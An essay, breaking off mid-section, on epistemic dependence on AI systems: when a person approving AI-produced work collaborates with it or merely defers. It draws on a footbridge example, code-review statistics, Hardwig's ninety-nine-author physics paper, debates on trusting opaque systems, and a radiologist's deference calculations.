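# Epistemic dependence on AI systems, and the line between collaboration and deference

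## The question, and the terms it needs

Epistemic dependence means relying on another's evidence or reasoning for a belief that one could not fully support oneself. Most of what anyone believes about medicine or engineering depends on others in this way, and until recently those others were nearly always people. AI systems now write software, produce designs and prove theorems for people who approve the work and act on it, often without being able to check it. It is not obvious whether a person who approves such work is still deciding together with the system or has handed over the decision and approves it only as a formality.

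Suppose a manager in a town's works department needs a new footbridge. She asks an AI system to design one that spans forty metres, stays within a fixed budget, and has no pier in the river, because boats use it. The system produces a design with a four-page summary and two hundred pages of calculations. She can follow the summary, and learns from it why steel suits the site better than concrete and how long the path will stay closed. She asks whether timber would do, but the system's timber version would cost more to maintain, so she goes back to steel. The calculations cover how far the deck will sway when a crowd walks over it. She signs off on the design, though she could not tell a sound page of these calculations from a faulty one.

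There is a good case for calling the decision hers, because she set the brief, could have refused, and will have to answer to the town council if the bridge has to close. There is also a case for calling it the system's, at least on the point that matters most to anyone using the bridge, because its calculations settled whether the bridge was safe and nothing she knew could have changed the result. The bridge required both the brief and the calculations, but that alone does not make the decision joint. A hiker and the maker of her map both contribute to the route she takes without deciding anything together. A joint decision is one that two or more parties make together, so that it belongs to all of them. Theories of shared intention address what this takes beyond two contributions. Shared intention means the attitudes of several agents that make what they do a joint activity rather than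 parallel action.

### Testimony, reliance and trust

The manager reads in the summary that the deck will stay within safe limits with three hundred people on it. If she believes this because she read it there, she is treating it as testimony, meaning a statement offered as true on which the hearer may base a belief. Many philosophers also require the speaker to intend to communicate something, which makes it doubtful whether an AI system can testify at all. The wider definition leaves that question open and keeps the feature that matters here. Dormandy (2020) points out in *Introduction*, a survey of philosophical work on trust and knowledge, that the hearer's evidence, if any, is about the speaker and not the subject. The manager doesn't know enough about swaying decks to judge the claim herself, and at best she knows something about the system that produced it.

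Philosophers disagree about how much of that she needs. Reductionists, in Dormandy's account, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker only if the hearer's evidence, on balance, makes it likely that what the speaker says is true. Their opponents hold that the hearer is entitled to believe the speaker until he finds signs of error or deceit. Some of them base this entitlement on the trust between the two people, and on that view it is unclear what part of it would apply to software.

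The manager currently depends on the system for her beliefs about both the cost and the sway. Given a week, she could work out the cost herself by calling some steel suppliers, but the time would not help her work out the sway. Her dependence there is opaque, meaning that she lacks the expertise to check the work even if she tried. Koskinen (2023) applies this term to modern collaborative research in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*.

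Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will perform. If it doesn't, the person relying on it may be disappointed but not betrayed. In the stock example, Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had overslept, their clocks would have been wrong, but they would have had no grievance against him. Trust, in the demanding sense that most philosophers reserve for the word, is reliance on an agent whom one can hold responsible and who could betray one. Dormandy distinguishes expecting *that* someone will do something from expecting it *of* them. A woman may expect *that* her partner will wash the dishes, because he usually does, without expecting it *of* him, because it is her turn. Conversely, a father may leave his teenage daughter alone in the house for a weekend to teach her to be trustworthy, expecting *of* her that she will look after it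 while doubting *that* she will. Social scientists often use "trust" to mean only the prediction that someone will do something.

By this standard, the manager relies on the AI system much as she relies on the crane that will lift the arch. If the calculations prove wrong, she may well feel betrayed by the company that sold her the system and vouched for it, rather than by the system itself. Philosophers disagree about whether she needs someone she can trust in this way. Koskinen thinks the common view that only accountable agents can be trusted creates a problem for science. *Of Opaque Oracles*, a reply to her, argues that a system's reliability is enough once trustworthy researchers have established it.

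### Four things that checking can mean

"A human checked it" may describe any of four activities, and they differ a good deal in what they demand and what they catch.

Redoing the work means producing a second answer without using the first. The manager could hire an engineering firm to calculate the sway from the drawings alone, then compare the two figures. Agreement is strong evidence if the firm and the system would have made different mistakes, but weak evidence if both took the same wrong crowd size from her brief. Redoing the calculation also takes about as much work as doing it the first time, which is why few people do it.

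Inspecting the steps means checking the two hundred pages line by line. A skilled reader can often check them faster than she could have written them, and when she finds a mistake she knows where it is. She is less likely to notice omissions, such as a wind load left out of the calculation.

Testing the results requires far less theory. Once the bridge is built, fifty volunteers can march across it in step while instruments record the movement, and the manager can read the instruments as well as anyone. But the test comes after the town has spent the money, and it covers only the kinds of crowd that somebody thought to try.

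Assessing the source's record requires no engineering. It means asking how many earlier bridges came from the same system, how they have performed, and who did the counting. This is the evidence about the speaker that Dormandy describes, and it has the corresponding weakness that it applies to this bridge only to the extent that this bridge resembles the earlier ones.

To have the system's work redone or inspected, the manager would have to pay an engineer, and she would then depend partly on the engineer instead of the system. That may be a large improvement, because she can hold an engineer responsible and the engineer is unlikely to make the same errors as the system. But she would still be taking someone else's word for what she believes about swaying decks.

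### Deference inside a shared decision

To defer is to let another's judgement settle a question in place of one's own. Dependence does not force anyone to do it. The manager could accept the sway figures, which she cannot check, and still reject the design because she wants a wider margin than the system allowed. Nor does deference require dependence, since a bridge engineer with a full diary might let the system settle a calculation that she could have done perfectly well herself. (Whether an authority's verdict *should* replace one's own reasons, the view known as preemption, is a separate question.)

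Collaboration can include deference, so the two are not opposite ends of a scale. When an architect and a structural engineer design a bridge together, the architect routinely defers to the engineer on loads, and the engineer defers to the architect on how the bridge should look from the bank. Each defers on a sub-question within a decision they share, and the design is still their joint work.

In a variant of the footbridge example, the manager attends every review and opens and approves all thirty drafts. The project file records a human at every step, but the drafts would have been the same without her. Because she added nothing, on any sensible reading she has collaborated less than the architect who never looks at a load table.

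Which questions a person hands over, and whether she knows she has, seems to matter more. Somewhere in the two hundred pages, the system set a limit on acceptable sway, which is partly a choice between comfort and cost. Someone who crosses with a walking stick might want a stiffer deck. The manager was competent to weigh this, but she was never asked, and she thinks she deferred on a matter of physics. Technical sub-questions often involve such choices, so a person can give up part of the decision about what to aim for while believing she has delegated only the arithmetic.

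How she deferred also matters. She used her own judgement in deciding to defer if she first looked into the system's earlier bridges and kept the power to halt construction, but not if she signed because the summary read well.

### Why the question presses now

The best figures are for software. In June 2026 Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, writes more than 80% of the code the company merges into its codebase. This is Anthropic's own count, and it measures the amount of code, not its importance. Another Anthropic figure is closer to the question of who decides, which is that Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that "leads" means the system completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person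 supervises, corrects and approves. The person can do all of that without understanding the result. The paper proposes that independent auditors question AI developers about the work they have accepted, to find out whether anyone understands it.

How much reviewing gets done is harder to learn from outside, but one company let researchers study it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm from January 2024 to April 2026. It counted pull requests, each a proposed change that colleagues can review before it enters the shared code. By the end, about 90% of pull requests carried the firm's label for AI authorship. The number of pull requests had tripled, while the number of reviewers had grown by half. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented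 fell from about 39% to about 21%. Approvals without a comment held steady at around half of all pull requests. Presumably some of those reviewers read the change and had nothing to say, while others approved it without reading it, but the records don't distinguish the two.

The share of changes that developers later had to reverse did not rise. In the terms set out above, inspection declined while a crude test of results kept showing no problem. He and colleagues take this only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because counts of reversed changes miss defects that surface slowly and code that becomes hard to maintain. The evidence also comes from a single firm that was unusually keen on AI and did not cap what its developers could spend on it.

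In the same data, He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that those with the AI label were no less likely to receive a human review. This is evidence against the explanation that people approve AI work without review because a machine wrote it. Attention fell for all changes because there were more of them to review. Bodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their former rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for changes without. They argue that the volume of output could overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

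If they are right, the manager and the software reviewer are both signing for work they have not checked, but for different reasons. The manager lacks the skill to check it, while the reviewer has the skill but not the time, so his dependence is not opaque. It may become so, because a lack of time to check can lead to a lack of skill. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help did worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding faults. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

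### Four working questions

Cases of this kind differ in several ways at once, so it helps to ask the four questions below about each. The questions are provisional. Nobody has derived them from a theory of joint decision, and they may fail to sort some cases.

Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, observe that for now the people who operate AI systems mostly specify the goals, while the systems form sub-goals and plans. For example, a passenger names the destination and the driverless car picks the lanes. That division is comfortable as long as the sub-goals contain nothing the person would have wanted to decide, but sometimes they do, as with the figure for acceptable sway.

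What could the human check, and in which of the four senses? This matters as much as what the human did check. A reviewer who skips a page he could have evaluated is in a different position from a manager who couldn't have evaluated it by reading it, even if both miss the same fault.

Could the human's reasons have changed the result? A veto gives the manager only limited influence, because it lets her stop the bridge but not use what she knows to shape it. Her question about timber gave her more, because a good answer would have changed her mind and a different budget would have changed the design. But more influence is not always better, since the town would have a worse bridge if her opinion had changed the sway calculations.

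At present, a person or a company usually answers for what an AI system does. Chai and Railton think the law could come to hold AI systems accountable much as it does corporations, which it can fine or break up even though they have no single mind. But they grant that existing law was not written with AI agents in view. Meanwhile, responsibility may fall on the person closest to the system. Bodkin and colleagues borrow M. C. Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for the position of someone who has to answer for a system she can neither understand nor control. The manager is not quite in that position, since she chose the system and could have sent its calculations to an engineer.

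## A physics paper whose authors could not check one another

In 1983 *Physical Review Letters* published a particle-physics paper that was three and a half pages long and had ninety-nine authors. They had fired a beam of high-energy light into liquid hydrogen at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to measure how often it produced charmed particles. These particles contain a charm quark and decay almost at once, so the physicists looked for them in photographs of the bubble trails that particles leave in the hydrogen. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) uses the paper as its main example of a result that no single person could vouch for.

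William Bugg, one of the authors, gave Hardwig estimates of the labour behind the paper. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years, and some fifty physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five groups in different places went through millions of photographs and measured 300,000 events that looked interesting. They found 47 in which a charmed particle seemed to have decayed, kept the 37 that passed every test, and calculated their result from those. The West Coast group needed about 60 person-years for its third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the analysis took about 180 person-years and the whole experiment about 280, or several working lives.

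Specialization was an obstacle as well as time. All ninety-nine were experimentalists, but they had different specialties, and many would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in the paper. None could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither they nor the experimentalists could have built the equipment. The paper was an extreme case, though less so in its own field. Of the 42 papers on elementary particles that the journal published in three months of that year, only five had a single author, and another five had more than forty.

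### Who knows the result?

Hardwig reduces work of this kind to a chain of five people. In the charm experiment, the chain might run as follows. Anna knows that the detectors identified particles correctly. Ben knows how strong the beam was. Carla takes Anna's word about the detectors, and knows that if they worked, the 37 events are real. David takes Carla's word about the events and Ben's about the beam, and knows how to calculate the result from the two. Emma takes David's word for the result.

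Philosophers have usually held that a person knows something if it is true, she believes it, and she has good reasons to believe it, by which they have usually meant evidence. Most of David's evidence concerns whether his colleagues know what they are talking about, and Hardwig does not count this as evidence for the result itself. Anna's detector tests supported the result just as strongly before David heard about them, and a chain of people taking one another's word has to end with someone who examined the evidence directly.

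Nobody in the chain has all the evidence, so if knowing the result requires having the evidence, no individual knows it. Hardwig rejects the further conclusion that nobody knows it at all, because then most of what research teams discover would not be knowledge either. He sees two alternatives. One is that David knows the result vicariously, because he knows that others know the parts he cannot vouch for. The other is that the team knows it, in which case David may say "we know" but not "I know".

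Hardwig (1985) left his readers to choose between vicarious knowledge and group knowledge. If knowledge can be vicarious, Emma could know the result without understanding it, which is odd. If the group is the knower, knowing still requires having the evidence, but the knower is no longer a person. In *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, de Ridder (2014) defends a version of the group view, arguing that scientific knowledge is collective where scientists depend on one another so heavily that only a group can meet the requirement of justification.

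### Character and track record

If David's reasons for believing the result are mostly reasons for believing his colleagues, they are only as good as his colleagues' honesty and care. Hardwig drew this conclusion in a second paper in 1991, in which he also accepted vicarious knowledge. Koskinen quotes his claim that the trustworthiness of a research community's members is "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge". According to Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, Hardwig argued that scientists' fear of losing their careers for faking data cannot explain why they are as reliable as they are, because institutions often fail to punish fraud or do so to little effect. On his view, David's trust in Anna's character partly justifies his belief about charmed particles.

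Several philosophers think this underestimates the evidence an individual can have. David has never tested the detectors, but he may know that Anna's earlier measurements held up, that other people have reported the same thing, and that she has no reason to lie. On their view, this is evidence that David himself has, so his belief does not rest on blind trust and the dilemma disappears.

In *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, Miller grants that people have such evidence but denies that it is always enough. In November 1919 Arthur Eddington announced that photographs of a solar eclipse had confirmed Einstein's theory of gravity, and the *New York Times* reported it the next day. Some historians argue that he had discarded, without a scientific reason, eighteen plates that would have favoured Newton. Miller imagines one newspaper reader in our world and a second in a world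 where Eddington's team did everything properly. Both readers have the same headline and grounds for respecting Eddington. Yet Miller holds that only the second reader knows that Einstein was right, so the difference must lie in evidence that other people have.

Another historian disputes this history and thinks there was a good reason to exclude the plates. A critic could also say that even the reader in the careful world lacks knowledge, because he would have believed the headline anyway. Miller replies that scientists cut corners often enough that the same is true of many things everyone counts as known.

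The individualist has a better case with the physicists than with newspaper readers, because people who have worked together for years know a good deal about each other's habits. But David cannot learn from Anna's record whether she was careful with the detectors this time, so he has to trust her.

### Two ways of being unable to check

"Could not check one another" covers two situations, which *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (Wagenknecht, 2014) names separately. A scientist's dependence on a colleague is opaque if she lacks the expertise to check his work, as the bridge manager did with the sway calculations, and translucent if she has the expertise but takes his word anyway.

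Much of the dependence in the charm experiment was probably translucent. The five groups did the same kind of work on different photographs, so a physicist in one group could have measured another group's pictures. He didn't because it would have taken several decades, but he could still have measured a few hundred as a spot check. His dependence on the people who designed the detectors was more likely opaque, and a spot check would not have helped him there.

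Scientists have other ways to judge colleagues whose work they cannot assess. Miller and Freiman describe a later field study in which Wagenknecht watched an interdisciplinary team at work. Its members asked one another for clarification and judged a colleague partly by how well the answers held up. They also relied on outward signs such as a well-known university or a selective journal. Those signs are weaker evidence than they look, because nobody knows how closely prestige corresponds to reliability. In another study, experimenters who doubted a published result believed it only after watching their peers in the laboratory and seeing that they had the necessary skills.

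### Why the ninety-nine still count as collaborators

The paper would not be a joint work if most of its authors had simply signed it. But according to Bugg, the few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team then met to argue about the methods of analysis and how to present them. An author who could not have repeated the analysis could still change the paper by finding a flaw or asking a question that the analysis's defenders could not answer. The authors also deferred to one another. A detector specialist took the beam specialist's word about the beam but was himself the authority on detectors.

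The authors also had to make choices that no measurement could settle. To count only genuine charm decays, they threw out every decay with fewer than two charged products, and every decay with exactly two that might have had a more ordinary source. A stricter rule excludes more false decays but also loses more real ones. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whose work Miller and Freiman summarise, argues that all research involves such trade-offs between false positives, false negatives and the rate at which it yields definite answers. Someone who relies on a colleague's results therefore also relies on her judgment about which mistakes matter most. The ninety-nine could ask the people who set the rule to defend it, and those people owed them an answer.

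They also had some protection against error and deceit after publication. Koskinen stresses that scientists must document their work so that other experts can check it later. With the photographs on file, a sceptic could measure the 37 events again or look for decays that the groups had missed. Journal reviewers provided another check, though readers have to trust that the reviewers read carefully. An author who invented data would have betrayed the others, and they could have held her responsible.

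### A classifier in a colleague's place

Suppose a team repeats the experiment and gives a third of the photographs to an image classifier, a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort pictures. It does the work of forty people and makes fewer mistakes than they did. Koskinen's 2023 paper implies that the team would still have lost something. Her argument runs in five steps:

1. Scientists depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, and they can manage this only through trust. Predicting that a colleague will perform well is not enough, because she could commit fraud, steal ideas or make trade-offs that the others would reject.
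2. Trust of this kind makes sense only towards an agent who can take responsibility for what it does.
3. An AI system cannot take responsibility, so scientists can rely on it but not trust it.
4. If nobody understands how the system reaches its results, no human can take informed responsibility for them on its behalf.
5. Scientists who use such a system therefore depend on something they cannot trust, and have nobody to trust in its place.

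The fourth step is there because physicists have always used instruments that they don't understand. Koskinen thinks they were entitled to, as long as somebody understood them. A physicist who uses a detector trusts the people who designed it, just as a person who crosses a bridge trusts the engineers and builders, because the designers know how it works and can defend their choices. She worries about systems that are opaque to everyone. She takes the idea from Paul Humphreys, who distinguished processes that a particular person doesn't understand from processes too fast and complex for any human being to follow. He thought in 2009 that computer simulations had already reached that point.

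The classifier, for example, might learn during training to miss decays with very faint tracks. This would be a trade-off between false alarms and missed decays, like the one the physicists argued about in their meeting, but nobody would have chosen it and perhaps nobody would know about it.

The first step looks weaker when a machine is involved. Much of the case for trust rests on the ways people let each other down, such as faking a result to advance a career, and an image classifier has no such motive. Wilholt's point about trade-offs still applies, because it does not depend on motives. It is Koskinen's best reason for thinking that a good success rate is not enough.

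### Reliability in place of trust

The most direct objection to her conclusion is that scientists don't need to trust the classifier if it works. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended this position in 2018 under the name computational reliabilism. They argued that a scientist may believe the output of a process she cannot follow if the process regularly gives correct results. She can find out whether it does by consulting validation tests, its history of successes and failures, and experts, and by checking whether its results stay stable when conditions change. Durán (2025) sorts these indicators into three types, which concern the algorithm's technical performance, the scientific practice around it, and how social processes contribute to reliability.

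Koskinen agrees that scientists use such systems this way, but objects that the account leaves out responsibility. She gives an example of how strangely a well-tested system can fail. Tom Brown and colleagues designed a small printed patch, a round jumble of colours, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. A physicist would notice if a classifier reported a toaster in a bubble chamber, but would be much less likely to notice if scratches on the film made it skip certain decays.

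In 2025 *Of Opaque Oracles* answered her with the counterexample of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. In a 2020 competition to predict structures that laboratories had determined but not yet published, its predictions for most of the proteins were nearly as accurate as experimental results. The paper argues that biologists can rely on AlphaFold2 because trustworthy researchers tested it, even though nobody understands what it learned.

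That is a good answer for proteins like those in the test, but a weaker one for others. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, points out that researchers mostly take AlphaFold's predictions at face value and build on them, for instance in designing drugs, with experiments coming much later. She still wants to count the predictions as scientific knowledge, so she gives up the idea that such knowledge can never be strongly opaque and draws on an account in which the knower is science as a whole rather than the individual scientist. Hardwig offered the same kind of group knowledge for ninety-nine colleagues who could not check one another's work.

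How much opacity matters also depends on how scientists use the output. Koskinen accepts Eamon Duede's argument that opacity does no harm when scientists use a system only to find promising ideas and then justify them by other means. (A proof that a small program can check is the clearest example, and has its own section below.) If the classifier picks out 47 candidate decays, physicists can measure all of them in the old way and need not care how it found them. But the paper's result was a rate, which also depends on the decays that the classifier missed among the pictures it rejected. Nobody will look through all of those pictures. The team can measure a random sample to estimate how many decays the classifier misses, although charm decays are so rare that the sample would have to be very large.

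### Are human colleagues any less opaque?

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, accepts that science needs trust but thinks Koskinen demands too much of whoever is trusted, since human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan can point to the plaques in the brain, describe her training and cite her record, but she can't fully explain her own thinking. If trust required that, nobody could trust a scientist. And if her three kinds of reason are enough, software can supply them too. Methods such as LIME and SHAP estimate how much each feature of a picture contributed to the classifier's output, and developers can test the estimate by hiding the feature and seeing whether the output changes.

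Peters thinks developers must do more than make the system accurate. They must also have experts verify it, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring it, and make sure its explanations are faithful enough to what it does. He concedes that current methods may have a long way to go. He thinks that when developers do all this, scientists can trust them to some degree, and he sees no reason why trust should be all or nothing.

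Koskinen had anticipated the comparison with human minds. She argues that scientists have to justify a claim in a way others can examine, however they arrived at it, so nobody accepts the claim because of what went on in someone's head. In a later reply, which Peters quotes, she adds that an after-the-fact analysis of a classifier does not let researchers check whether its decisions were acceptable. Peters answers that it sometimes does, for example by showing that a sensitive feature such as race or gender affected the outcome.

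Peters seems right that people's explanations of their own judgements can be inaccurate, and that scientists manage anyway. But a physicist who explains her rule for rejecting decays also commits herself to following it, and her colleagues can hold her to it if she breaks it on the next photograph. A SHAP analysis describes how the classifier treated one picture, with no commitment about how it will treat the next. The developers could promise that the classifier will follow a rule, but only if they could tell when it was about to depart from that rule.

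### Part colleague, part instrument

Koskinen finds that calling the classifier a quasi-agent, because it now fills a colleague's place, describes the problem without solving it. The team would depend on the classifier as if it were a colleague, but nobody would answer for it as a colleague does. Newer systems fill the role more convincingly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as "epistemic agents" because they can pursue epistemic goals on their own and actively shape what people collectively know. Both features could make the reliability of these systems more important, but they don't make the systems answerable.

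In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) suggests treating an AI system as if it were a human witness where the two are alike in the relevant respects. This would let us use what philosophers already know about witnesses without settling what the system is. A scientist choosing between two systems, for example, has much the same problem as a layman choosing between two experts. Bell doubts that it helps much to coin terms such as "AI-testimony" or stretch old concepts to cover machines, as some philosophers have done. The comparison with witnesses is less useful for deciding whom to blame, because Bell assumes that current systems have no intentions.

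The last proposal Koskinen examines treats the physicist and the classifier as a single extended agent, with the human taking responsibility for the whole. Philosophers disagree about what this would require. Ronald Giere thought that a telescope and its astronomers could form one system for producing knowledge, but that only the people in it were agents. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow extended agents, provided that the human can notice and respond when something goes wrong. A physicist can't do that when the classifier passes over a decay. Andy Clark drops the condition because people don't monitor their own memories either.

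Clark's version might fit an opaque classifier, but Koskinen thinks it fits scientific practice badly. In Clark's earlier work with David Chalmers, something counted as part of a person's mind only if she accepted the information it provided more or less automatically. Scientists don't accept their classifiers' outputs that way, so they keep testing them. They don't accept memory automatically at work either. Historians, for instance, question a recollection before accepting it as evidence. A scientist can stop thinking about an ordinary instrument once she is used to it because she or its designers could explain it if asked, but no such explanation is available for an opaque classifier.

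### Who may sign the paper

Journals have settled the practical side of this by limiting authorship to those who can be accountable for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, sets four conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the research, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Being accountable means making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about the accuracy or integrity of any part. In May 2023 the committee added that researchers should not list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for the work. Human authors must disclose their use of AI and remain responsible for what it produced. *Nature* and *Science* had ruled out AI authors that January.

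The ICMJE's definition fits the charm experiment surprisingly well. An author must make sure that questions about the paper get answered, but need not be able to check every part of it. David could promise that because he knew whom to ask about the detectors.

Accountability alone does not make someone a collaborator. If the head of a laboratory accepted full blame for a paper to which she contributed nothing, the ICMJE would rightly refuse to call her an author. It is less clear that every collaborator must be accountable. Suppose an AI system proposed a rule for rejecting doubtful decays, defended it in the team's meeting, and changed it when a physicist found a flaw. It would have contributed more to the team's reasoning than an author who kept the magnets running and skipped the meeting. Accountability includes giving reasons, responding to objections, and bearing the consequences of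 being wrong. An AI system can do some version of the first two, though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer, but it cannot bear the consequences. Readers who need to hold someone to account for a false result therefore have good reason to want only people listed as authors, though that reason has little to do with how much of the thinking those people did.

The rule is hardest on the people who sign, because by listing themselves as the only authors they promise to resolve questions about a classifier's work as well as their own. If a reader asks why the classifier rejected a certain photograph, they may have no answer. They can still keep every photograph, including the rejected ones, and measure enough of them to estimate how many decays the classifier missed. If they have kept only its list of candidates, they cannot make that estimate or do what they promised.

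## A clinician and a more accurate diagnostic system

Many of the ninety-nine physicists relied on colleagues whose work they could not have done themselves. A radiologist who reads scans alongside an AI system may be able to do the system's work, though less well. Suppose an emergency doctor orders a scan to decide whether to start treatment for blood clots in the lungs, and a program marks the scan as showing a clot or not. The radiologist can open the same images, follow the arteries branch by branch, and look closely at the spot the program has highlighted, but she can't inspect the steps that led to its answer. She signs the report, and if it is wrong she will have to explain why.

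The clinician and the system agree on most scans. On some scans, the system marks a clot where she sees none, and she knows it has been right more often than she has over the past year.

### Replacing her judgement or adding to it

According to the preemption view, an authority's verdict on a question should replace one's own reasons. Joseph Raz developed this idea in his work on authority, and Linda Zagzebski applied it to belief. On this view, a radiologist who recognises the system as an authority should believe what it reports. She may still notice a grey patch in an artery, but the patch no longer counts for or against a clot.

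The main support for preemption is the track-record argument. If the system reliably outperforms her, she will be right most often by adopting its verdict every time. Whenever she lets her own opinion tip the balance, she prefers a worse source to a better one. In *Deference to Experts*, a survey of this debate, Worsnip grants that an ideal reasoner could give her own reading exactly the small weight it deserves. But people are often overconfident, and someone who means to give her own view a little weight may end up giving it a lot. Ignoring it may reduce her accuracy only a little by comparison, and it is a rule she can follow.

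Defenders of the total-evidence view, including Christoph Jäger, Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, think the radiologist should weigh the program's verdict together with her own reasons. Lackey objects that preemption goes wrong when an authority's claim is obviously absurd. If the program reported a lung clot on a knee scan, the radiologist should reject the report, and she could do so only by using her own reasons.

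Worsnip thinks that if this objection is right, preemption cannot hold in every case, though the objection has less force against deferring to a consensus of experts than to a single one. He also finds preemption more plausible for people who are outright incompetent to judge the evidence, since if they try to weigh it, they will probably make things worse. That reasoning would apply to the bridge manager and the sway calculations, but it does not apply to a radiologist, who can read scans competently even though the system reads them better.

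### Ninety-five per cent against eighty

How much weight the clinician should give her own opinion depends on how often she and the system are wrong, and on which scans. Suppose the system is right in 95% of cases and she is right in 80%, with the same rates for patients with and without a clot. Suppose also that half of the patients have a clot, and that her errors and the system's are independent, so she is no more likely to misread a scan that the system gets wrong than any other. On average, 100 scans would give these results:

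| | She is right | She is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The system is right** | 76 | 19 |
| **The system is wrong** | 4 | 1 |

The clinician and the system disagree on 23 scans, and the system is right on 19 of those, or about 83%. If she follows it every time, 95 reports will be correct. If she overrides it in a random half of their disagreements, accuracy falls to 87.5%, which eliminates half of the system's advantage over her.

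A radiologist who weighs all the evidence correctly will write the same reports as one who follows the system, because when she and the system disagree, the odds are 19 to 4 that the system is right. Her own opinion changes only her confidence in the system's diagnosis, which should be about 83% when they disagree and 99% when they agree. Under preemption it would be 95% either way. This difference can matter if she has a third option, such as repeating the scan. If the hospital repeated every scan on which the diagnosis was less than 90% certain, she would order 23 repeats on the total-evidence view and none under preemption.

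Now suppose she can recognise a kind of scan on which she is right 97% of the time, perhaps because she trained at a hospital that saw many patients with an unusual malformation of the arteries. If the system is still 95% reliable on these scans, she will be right in about 63% of their disagreements (0.97 × 0.05 against 0.03 × 0.95), and she should override it. Overriding raises her accuracy by two percentage points on scans that really are of this kind, but lowers it by fifteen on ordinary scans that she mistakes for them. It therefore helps only if at least 88% of the scans she picks out are of this kind.

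In this example, the two views lead to different diagnoses only when the clinician has better information than the system and knows that she does. On every other scan, she reports the system's diagnosis, whatever she thought of the images.

This result depends partly on the assumption that half the patients have a clot. If only one in ten has one, a positive mark from the system is correct 68% of the time. If she looks at the same scan and sees no clot, the probability falls to 35%, so she should reject the mark even though she is the less reliable reader. Neither her doubt nor the rarity of clots would outweigh the mark alone, but together they do. Following the system in every case would still give 95% accuracy, while rejecting the positive marks she doubts would give 96.7%. The track-record argument leaves this out because it compares the two readers' overall records, not their records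 on particular kinds of disagreement.

Their errors are also unlikely to be independent, since both read the same images and may miss the same faint clot. At the extreme, she would be wrong on every scan that the system gets wrong. The system would then be right whenever they disagreed, and when they agreed, they would be right 94% of the time instead of 99%. Shared errors therefore give her more reason to follow the system when they disagree and less reason to be reassured when they agree.

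### Deferring an opinion and deferring a decision

*Deference done better* (2021) argues that deferring to an expert on opinions means deferring on decisions too. If so, the clinician can't defer to the system's opinion about the clot and still keep the decision for herself. The paper defines deferring to an expert as preferring, for every decision, to use the expert's opinions rather than one's own. It shows that this is equivalent to always expecting the expert's estimates to be more accurate than one's own.

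Suppose the system reports a 30% chance of a clot and the clinician would have said 5%. The probability affects whether to start a blood thinner, repeat the scan, or send the patient home. If she would use the system's 30% for the first two choices but her own 5% for the third, she has not deferred in this sense. The definition is meant to handle experts who are unsure whether they deserve deference. An older kind of rule, which says her probability should be 30% if the expert's is 30%, leads to contradictions when applied to such experts. Under the usual fix for that rule, she can count as deferring to someone she regards as an anti-expert.

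Decisions also depend on how bad each mistake would be. In the model of radiologists' decisions in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), a doctor treats when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a missed case. If missing a clot is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat whenever the probability of a clot is above 10%. She can take the probability from the system and still choose this threshold herself, or leave that choice to the treating doctor and the patient. But if the system marks only "clot" or "no clot", the threshold is already built in, and by following its marks she also accepts somebody else's view of how bad each mistake is, as the bridge manager did with the limit on sway.

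The EU Court of Justice took a similar view of credit scores in December 2023, when it ruled on a complaint about SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving their score. EU data protection law restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number, while the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the law would have a gap, since the lender generally can't explain the score and the agency wouldn't have to. Unlike the lender, a radiologist has examined the evidence herself. But if she follows the system on every scan, as she should in the simplest version of the example, her own reading doesn't affect the report.

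### Lange's four exceptions

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) tries to keep the benefits of deference without preemption. He starts from three objections that philosophers had raised about human authorities and argues that each is more serious for AI.

An authority may not have considered everything a less expert person knows. For instance, the program may receive only the images, while the radiologist also has the patient's blood tests. Lange worries that a system's strong record encourages users to assume it has already taken their reasons into account.

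Lackey objects that preemption can also trap people who have learned to trust the wrong authority, because it requires them to set aside the reasons that might have made them doubt that authority. Lange adds that a human expert may hesitate or contradict himself, whereas an AI system gives few such signs. He is thinking partly of systems that control what their users see and read. The objection seems weaker for a diagnostic program whose results a hospital can compare with later tests.

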